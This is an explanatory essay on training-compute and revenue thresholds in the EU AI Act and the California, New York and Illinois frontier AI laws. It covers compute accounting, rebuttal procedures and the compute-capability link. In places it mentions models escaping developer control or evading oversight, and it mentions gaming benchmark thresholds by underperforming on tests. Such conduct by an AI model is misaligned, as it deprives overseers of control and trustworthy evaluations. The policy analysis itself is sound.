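# Revenue and Compute Thresholds in Frontier AI Safety Law

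## What a threshold decides in a frontier AI law

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, and the European Union's much broader AI Act includes similar rules. The laws address rare but large harms. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control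 of its developer or user. New York and Illinois use the same definition. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes all three state laws as built on one template.

Legislators did not want these duties to fall on everyone who trains a model, so each of these four laws contains a threshold, or trigger, which is the measurable condition that brings a model or developer under a legal duty. The condition is an amount of computation, sometimes together with an amount of revenue.

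### What the laws require

The state laws mainly require disclosure. Their central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, the framework must cover, among other things, the capability levels the developer considers dangerous, the mitigations it applies, the security of its unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades the company's oversight. The developer must publish and follow the framework. Each new frontier model also needs a transparency report, which at its simplest gives the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to a state office. California allows 15 days, while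 the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allow 72 hours. Illinois also requires the larger developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no state had done before, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

None of these requirements sets a level of safety. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures, and developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Complying mostly takes people and time, because developers have to write the framework, run the assessments behind it, maintain an incident process and, in Illinois, work with auditors.

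A law could set no numerical threshold and apply to any model dangerous enough to warrant it, but a developer would then have to assess its model's risk to learn whether the law required it to assess that risk. Toner and Fist, who wrote up a series of workshops on frontier regulation that two Washington think tanks held in 2023, cite a proposal of this kind by Anderljung and colleagues. It defines a frontier model as one that there is good reason to believe could have dangerous capabilities, and a developer that never assessed its model would never acquire that reason. Applying the law to every "foundation model" would be too broad. SB 53 defines one as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, and many small models from university groups fit that definition.

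### Proxies and their errors

The same problem arises in older law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. One of its examples is the US Fair Labor Standards Act. A business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue does not meet the Act's test for enterprise coverage, so it is not subject to the Act's recordkeeping duties.

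Suppose one restaurant brings in $450,000 a year and cheats its cooks out of overtime, while another brings in $550,000 and pays everyone properly. The law is meant to ensure that workers get their wages, but officials can check revenue more readily, so revenue serves as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the law is meant to protect. If revenue alone decides who must keep records, a threshold between the two figures misclassifies both restaurants. The honest one must keep records even though it poses little risk, which is called over-inclusion. The one that cheats is exempt even though it poses a high risk, which is called under-inclusion.

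Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Raising it to $1 million would exempt more honest restaurants from the paperwork, but also more cheats, and lowering it to $100,000 would bring both groups back in. To reduce both errors, a legislature needs a proxy that tracks the harm more closely. Even then some error remains because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides them at a single point.

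Frontier AI law is concerned with the risk of catastrophe, and a threshold's two possible errors burden different people. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing resembling a catastrophic risk. Under-inclusion leaves a dangerous system outside the law meant to cover it, and the public bears the risk. Which error is worse depends a good deal on the duty. A legislature can tolerate covering many harmless developers if the duty is to publish a web page and a contact address, but fewer if it is an annual audit. This is a reason to suspect that a single threshold for all duties is a poor design.

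### What a threshold can count

Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds for foundation models into four classes. Developer-level thresholds are based on a property of the company, such as its head count or revenue. For example, a US workplace-safety rule excuses businesses with at most ten employees from keeping certain injury logs. Cost-level thresholds are based on the resources that went into the model, whether money, data, energy or computation. They include thresholds on training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single arithmetic step. Model-level thresholds are based on what the finished model can do, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. US product law similarly limits the lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. Impact-level thresholds are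 based on how far a model has spread. The EU's Digital Services Act uses this kind of threshold to single out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The paper's example of a cost-level threshold from outside AI is a Clean Air Act rule that requires permits for facilities emitting 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of facility. The comparison is slightly awkward because the pollutant is already part of the harm, while arithmetic operations are harmless in themselves. A compute threshold is therefore only as good as the link between the number of operations and what the resulting model can do.

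The report mainly advises legislatures to choose the class of threshold that fits the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to shelter start-ups should look at head count or revenue, and one that worries about the misuse of particular capabilities should look at how models score on tests of them. By that rule, a law meant to prevent catastrophe should presumably start with the model itself. All four laws start with training compute instead, for practical reasons.

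One consideration is timing. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it has to budget for it. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and usage figures only after release, so neither can sensibly trigger a duty about how to train the model. Another consideration is agreement on method. There are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute, but Bommasani and colleagues consider it unsettled which evaluations of dangerous capability deserve trust. They also ask whether an outsider can check the figure. Their report warns of widespread "null compliance", citing an earlier New York AI law that left companies to decide for themselves whether it applied to them. Outsiders can check compute reasonably well, but only if data center operators monitor who uses their machines. SB 53 incorporates all of these considerations by requiring California's Department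 of Technology to review the law's definitions each year and weigh how early, how simply and how verifiably anyone can apply them.

### Harm, means and measurement

Legislators can use a threshold to answer three questions: who could cause the harm, who can afford to comply with the duty, and what a regulator can measure. Arguments about thresholds often go wrong because the parties have different questions in mind.

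Training compute helps identify who could cause the harm because, as Toner and Fist explain, the compute used to train a model of a given type correlates strongly with what the model can do. A regulator can also measure it, with the qualifications above. It only incidentally indicates who can afford the duty. The most compute-intensive models of 2023 cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high compute threshold automatically exempted smaller developers, which Toner and Fist counted in its favor. But a young company with almost no revenue can raise the money for a training run from investors, and if computation gets cheaper, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will cover poorer developers.

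Revenue is a fair guide to who can pay for compliance staff. It is also easy to measure, since companies already record it for accounting and tax purposes, and a developer knows last year's figure before this year's duties begin. But revenue has no direct connection with danger, and a developer's sales don't show whether its model could help someone with a pathogen. A model with many paying customers has more chances to do damage, so revenue seems relevant to harms that accumulate over many users, but less so to the incidents that SB 53 defines, where one user with a weapons project could be enough. California's legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic thresholds based on company size.

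SB 53 almost explicitly uses its compute threshold to address capability and its revenue threshold to address a developer's resources. It requires the Department of Technology to consider each year how to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on the frontier of AI development and the definition of a large frontier developer focused on "well-resourced" developers.

Developers may try to evade either threshold. Toner and Fist note that when US rules made financial institutions report transactions above $10,000, many people and businesses split large transactions into smaller ones. The drafters of the state laws seem to have expected similar evasion, because the laws add the compute used in later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, and the revenue of affiliated companies to the developer's own.

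### The ladder-pulling charge

Affordability matters not only for fairness to small firms but also because leading AI companies are often accused of backing safety rules to keep smaller rivals from catching up. The strongest version of this ladder-pulling charge doesn't assume that anyone is lying. Much of the cost of a risk framework, a set of assessments and an audit is the same whether a company has fifty employees or five thousand, so a duty that is minor for an incumbent may take a serious share of a newcomer's money and attention. The incumbents have also largely paid this cost already, since the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks industry practice before any law required them, according to the findings in SB 53. A statute that makes those practices mandatory for everyone raises their rivals' costs and leaves their own about the same. The leaders also employ many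 of the people who understand the technology well enough to draft the definitions. Toner and Fist list capture by powerful incumbents among the dangers of frontier regulation, and their own workshops enlisted staff from Microsoft and OpenAI as technical contributors. A company can sincerely fear catastrophe and still profit from the rule, and legislators can't tell from its request for regulation which motive is behind it. If the charge is right, the public gives up competition in exchange for documents that the leading companies would have published anyway.

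### Compute admits, revenue sorts

The US state laws use both compute and revenue thresholds, starting with compute. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) is a frontier developer and has some basic duties. A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year is a large frontier developer and also has heavier duties, such as publishing a framework.

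A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and no frontier model has no duties under these laws. A start-up with $20 million in sales that trains a model past 10^26 operations must provide a short transparency report and report incidents, but it need not publish a framework. If its sales pass $500 million, it must publish one the year after. Critics are right that revenue has nothing to do with danger, but the objection applies only partly to these laws, because revenue alone never brings a company under them, and low revenue only exempts a frontier developer from the heavier duties.

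The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. Maldonado notes that the developer may rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models.

Two of the state laws have yet to take effect. On March 27, 2026, New York's governor signed the amendment that gave the RAISE Act its current tests, according to Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on July 6. Congress has not overridden any of the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November that the main attempts so far were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a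 statute.

| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | Effect of the tests | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Rebuttable presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Compute alone: basic duties. Both: heavier duties | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same two tiers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
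| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same two tiers, with an annual independent audit in the upper one | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

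## How the European and American compute thresholds work

The AI Act and the American state laws both count training operations, but they give the count a different legal status. Under the state laws, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model. The AI Act defines its category by capability and treats 10^25 operations only as evidence that a model belongs in it. A developer can contest that evidence, and a model can qualify without reaching 10^25 operations, so the European rule needs procedures that California's does not.

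### From a capability to a number

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The model's developer, which the Act calls a provider, must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The European Commission enforces these rules.

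The definition of high-impact capabilities is relative, so a model that equalled the best of 2024 might no longer meet it two years later, even if the model hasn't changed. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects the required level to change as capabilities and risks do. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

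A model can't be compared with other models before it exists, so Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies then developed.

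The guidelines also use a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the systemic-risk duties begin. They treat a model as general-purpose, and so subject to documentation and copyright duties, if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech meets it but isn't general-purpose, because it performs only a narrow set of tasks.

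Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, the provider should estimate the total before the main training run starts, so the two weeks may begin before that run does. The notice includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method used to reach it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total, because later training also counts. For example, if the main run takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP and subsequent training takes another 1.5 × 10^24, the model crosses the threshold during the subsequent training.

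### Rebuttal and designation

A provider may argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model won't match the most advanced ones. In its guidelines, the Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises adding details of the architecture, data and training methods. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider should find it easier to make the case for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 than for one at 10^26.

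Safety measures do not support a provider's argument that its model lacks the risk. If a model could assist an attacker but refuses to, the Commission still considers the risk present and treats the refusals as part of the mitigation that the Act requires. The provider's duties continue after it files an argument and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

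Rebuttal can therefore correct over-inclusion, but it takes substantial work, because a provider must already know a good deal about its model's capabilities to escape a duty to study them. A successful rebuttal saves the provider more of the continuing work of assessment and incident reporting than of the initial evaluation.

To cover models that the compute threshold misses, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The criteria for designation, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces from Annex XIII, include the number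 of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output.

The Commission can designate only models that come to its attention, and the provider's duties start only when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If a developer conceals that its model has crossed 10^25, the Commission can still designate the model, but it can also fine the provider and treat the duties as having applied since the model first met the condition.

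### Moving the European line

Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". It does this through a delegated act, which changes details of an EU law without a full new legislative procedure. Recital 111 in the Act's explanatory preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the figure as an "initial threshold" to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks.

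The Commission had not changed the threshold by July 27, 2026, and the consolidated Article 51 of that date still sets it at 10^25. The consolidated text incorporates the AI Omnibus, the Act's first substantive amendment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the Omnibus delayed many duties for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models on schedule. Under the guidelines' timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models with fines since August 2, 2026.

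The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to combine a model's scores on diverse existing benchmarks into a simple measure of general capability, which might supplement the compute threshold. The Commission could then compare a model directly with the most advanced ones, but the scores would come too late for a notice before training.

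It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defense of these rules, Heim and Koessler (2024) give reasons for both. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which favors lowering the threshold. But researchers may learn that models just above it are harmless, and cheaper hardware lets developers with less money cross it, so there are also reasons to raise it. Article 51 has some of the same tension. It lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to revise the threshold, which favors lowering it if the aim is to catch a fixed level of danger. But the Act's category is the most advanced models of the day, and as those use more compute, a fixed threshold covers models further and further behind them, which favors raising it.

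Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act do not exempt small companies. A start-up with ten employees and no revenue that trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations must send the same notice as Google and faces the same presumption. The Act excuses developers who release models under a free and open-source license from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

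In practice, the price of computation protects small developers. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 training run at about $7 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and leaving out staff and experiments. A well-funded start-up can afford that. Heim and Koessler also cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so the same run would cost about half as much two years later.

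### The American line

The American figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies that trained or planned to train a model above that figure to notify the federal government, report how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in SB 53, and New York and Illinois later adopted it.

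According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds represents only about 20 months of growth. A developer at the frontier would therefore pass the European threshold with one generation of models and the American threshold with the next or the one after.

SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer toward the total. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized body of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a frontier model,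 because the combined total exceeds 10^26 even though neither stage does alone.

California counts both integer operations, which work on whole numbers, and floating-point operations, which work on numbers with a fractional part. The AI Act counts only floating-point operations. This difference matters little today because most training uses floating-point arithmetic, but Heim and Koessler point out that this could change. A developer that moved its training to integers would lower its European count but not its Californian one.

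Anyone with the compute figures can apply SB 53's threshold, but the law has no counterpart to rebuttal or designation for correcting the result in particular cases. A developer that uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations on a mediocre model is still a frontier developer, and no California official can bring a developer under the law for building an excellent model with 9 × 10^25. The Department of Technology can recommend a new definition in its annual review, but the legislature would have to enact it.

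### Working out the number

For a large language model of the ordinary kind, the Commission's guidelines give a simple approximation:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and fragments of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

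Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is nearly four times the European threshold but well under half the American one. So the EU presumes the model poses systemic risk, but it isn't a frontier model under the state laws.

The formula needs care with models that use only part of themselves at a time. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total, but each token passes through only about 37 billion of them. This design is called a mixture of experts. With the 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the calculation is:

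6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek-V3 is therefore below both thresholds. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, well above the European threshold. The guidelines define the parameter term as the model's total, but they offer the formula only for some "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For other models, their more general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. Unused parameters add no operations, so the smaller figure is correct.

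A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilization, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would cross the European threshold in a little over three weeks and the American one in just under eight months.

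Under the guidelines, a provider's estimate should, in its best judgment, be accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith might therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25. Such an error won't matter for most models, because they fall far from the threshold.

### What goes into the count

Deciding which operations count toward a model's compute is harder than adding them up. As a general rule, the Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a broader standard covering everything technical the developer spends on the project, because they expect companies to move work into whatever category the law leaves out. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial training run.

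| Activity | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts |
| Synthetic data that others have openly released | Does not count | Does not count |
| Failed experiments with discarded results | Do not count | Count |
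| Training the developer's own teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Counts |
| Testing a model for dangerous capabilities | Does not count | Does not count if done only to reduce risk |

Synthetic data is training data produced by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, since the developer needed them all to find those 10. It doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public data.

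The Commission's compute count excludes failed runs whose only benefit is what the researchers learned. Casper and colleagues object that developers often train several versions of a model and keep the best, so the discarded versions are an integral part of the work. They have a point that developers could game the exclusion, but counting every failure would make the total a worse guide to capability, because a laboratory that wasted half its operations would report twice as much compute as an efficient competitor with an equally capable model.

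For reinforcement learning, the Commission counts the compute used to update the model's parameters. The compute used to generate the model's attempts during training presumably also counts, under the rule for private synthetic data. Developers may exclude the compute used to train a separate reward model, which scores those attempts.

Heim and Koessler excluded all these later stages for practical reasons. The research relating compute to performance measured pre-training compute, and developers fine-tune the same model many times, so each version would need a new count. Fine-tuning also usually used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Since they wrote in 2024, developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning, which considerably weakens the argument that later stages use little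 compute. Heim and Koessler also acknowledged that improvements after pre-training could already raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

The most consequential disagreement is over knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher, 10^23 to generate private training examples with it, and 2 × 10^24 to train the student. The Commission's guidelines count only the last two, so the student's total is 2.1 × 10^24, far below the European threshold. Casper and colleagues' principles also count the teacher's training, which brings the total to about 5.2 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

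Casper and colleagues illustrate the loophole with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million, but that figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model whose outputs helped to improve it. But one teacher can have dozens of students, some small enough to run on a phone, and counting the teacher's entire training compute toward each student's total would bring many weak models under the law. The Commission has avoided this over-inclusion, but its approach misses a student whose abilities do approach its teacher's.

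When one company modifies another's model, the Commission's guidelines treat the modifier as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, this would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the modifier can neither learn nor estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently use that much compute. Casper and colleagues observe that modest further training can substantially change what a highly capable model can do. A company that modified a model this way would have none of a provider's duties.

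A single compute total is hard for outsiders to check, whatever the rules. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an itemized report that auditors can examine, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. The Commission asks only that providers document their assumptions, methods and uncertainties.

### Compute as a first filter

Despite these difficulties, Heim and Koessler defend the use of compute by comparing it with the alternatives. Compute is easy to calculate, known early and expensive to buy in quantity, and they point out that a cloud company can verify it without seeing the model's design or data.

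Heim and Koessler also argue that compute thresholds are harder to evade than benchmark thresholds. A developer that wants to stay under a benchmark threshold might train its model to do badly on that test while losing little capability elsewhere. With a given architecture and training method, though, a developer can cut compute only by accepting a less capable model, which is what the regulator wanted. Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability over time, but Heim and Koessler class these as technical progress, not evasion. The argument is weaker where the accounting rules have gaps, because a developer can lower its total and keep the capability by shifting work from a student model to a teacher model whose compute isn't counted.

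Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. They conclude that compute should serve only as an initial filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator and examine the model, and the safeguards required should depend on the results. In their view, the law may also require some precautions from the start, such as protecting the weights from theft, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

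The European rule mostly follows this design, in their view. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 operations must assess the model and mitigate the risks it finds, but the Act doesn't base particular safeguards on the number of operations. The frameworks that SB 53 requires of larger developers work similarly. The main difference is that in Europe the Commission can find a provider's assessment or mitigation inadequate, while California leaves the standard to the developer.

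Heim and Koessler also hold that a cruder proxy should trigger lighter duties. A notice or a short transparency report is easily light enough. Illinois's annual audit is harder to justify on compute alone. The state applies a revenue test before requiring the audit, but that test shows only that the developer can pay for it. The case for auditing one developer's model and not another's still depends on how closely training compute tracks dangerous capability.

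## How well training compute tracks dangerous capability

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with more operations are more dangerous. For this to be true, more compute must make models more capable in general, and greater general capability must lead to dangerous abilities. Researchers have good evidence for the first condition, at least among the largest models, and much less for the second.

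### Compute and general capability

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its average error at this task, called the loss, falls smoothly as the developer adds data and compute, a pattern described by scaling laws. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that scaling laws suited regulators because they could use a model's inputs to forecast roughly how capable it would be, and the most important input was scarce chips that only a few large companies could afford.

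A low loss is not yet a useful skill, so the link to capability has to come from tests. Most tests become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

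score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%, and α sets how quickly scores rise as C rises above D. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to the scores alone, without compute data. The resulting estimates of C still rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Among Meta's Llama models of the same generation, which share a training recipe, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to C on average. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart on the same scale.

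Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of the difference between models comes from compute and how much from skill. They compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Models trained with ten times the compute had about 2.2 times the odds of answering a question correctly, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance among the best models of each period, but only 32% of the variation across all 809.

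The two figures differ because the top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while algorithmic improvements shared across the field contributed a factor of 7.5. Below the frontier, know-how mattered more. Even after Mertens and colleagues controlled for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

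Training compute is therefore a good way to identify the most capable current models but a mediocre way to rank the rest. It suits the European category, which the AI Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. It is less suited to a law aimed at a fixed level of danger, because models below the frontier may also reach that level.

### From general capability to danger

Published studies relate compute to general benchmarks, and there seems to be no comparable study for dangerous abilities. MMLU-Pro, for example, doesn't test whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen or break into a power company's network. *Data Insights*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) trailed closed models by six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index, but that lag doesn't measure compute.

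The evidence for the second part of the assumption is therefore indirect, and rests on the tendency of skills to rise together. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its general capabilities index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. The correlation is high partly because the index is built from those benchmarks, and the lowest was 0.46. Developers also specialize. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's general index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but trailed Fable in software engineering by 164 to 167, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Finding software flaws is closer to software engineering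 than to a general average, so the model with the higher general score does not necessarily pose the greater cyber risk.

A small model trained for one dangerous purpose is harder to catch with a compute threshold. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that regulators should test directly for abilities that someone could turn into a weapon, including in small, specialized systems. A chemical test, for example, would check whether the system can design a new toxic molecule or propose a workable way to make one, since describing a known nerve agent proves little. A mid-2025 search by Epoch AI found no publicly disclosed biology models above 10^25 FLOP, so a specialized model that could help design a pathogen would probably have fallen below both the European and the American thresholds. A lower threshold wouldn't have caught it either, because the frontier laws cover only general-purpose models.

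The indirect case is reasonable for general-purpose models, because a model probably couldn't guide a novice through a laboratory procedure without substantial general scientific competence. But the link between compute and capability has been loosening in four ways.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each operation, through better designs, better training methods and better data. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for the same ability two years later is:

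10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

That is just above the European threshold and far below the American one. At sixfold a year, it is:

10^26 ÷ 6^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

which is below both.

Nobody knows the true rate of algorithmic progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold, with estimates from different families of Llama models ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho surveyed the literature and guessed tenfold, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest prominent estimate is sixtyfold, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the compute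 of the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then averages the slopes using subjective weights.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | What 10^26 FLOP falls to after two years |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | 2.5 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | 10× | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| MIRI | 60× | 2.8 × 10^22 |

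The values in the last column span a factor of nearly a thousand. Epoch AI attributes this mainly to scarce data. Developers often don't disclose their compute, few benchmarks last long enough to show a trend, and a trend line may be fitted to only a handful of models. Ho also reports a criticism of one of his earlier papers, which assumed that all laboratories were equally efficient at any given time. If that assumption is wrong, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

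Part of the measured gain may also come from scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress to a few changes, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over its predecessor grows with the size of the training run. A decade of algorithmic progress may have made training runs of 10^16 operations only about twenty times more efficient, compared with several thousand times for the largest runs. If so, the compute needed to produce a dangerous ability would fall from 10^26 to 10^24 operations long before it came within reach of a hobbyist's computer. But the supporting experiments went no higher than about 10^18 operations, so applying the finding to frontier models requires a long extrapolation.

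I put more weight on the low end of these estimates than on MIRI's figure, but even threefold a year is hard for a legislature to keep up with. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that lowering the threshold will eventually not be enough, and governments will also have to find training runs on small, unmonitored clusters. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become impossible.

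### Reasoning at the time of use

A model also uses computation when it answers, which is called inference. It may reason through a long chain of intermediate steps, or make many attempts and keep the best one. The training count doesn't include any of this. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on inference compute. As an illustration, it describes an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or make many attempts.

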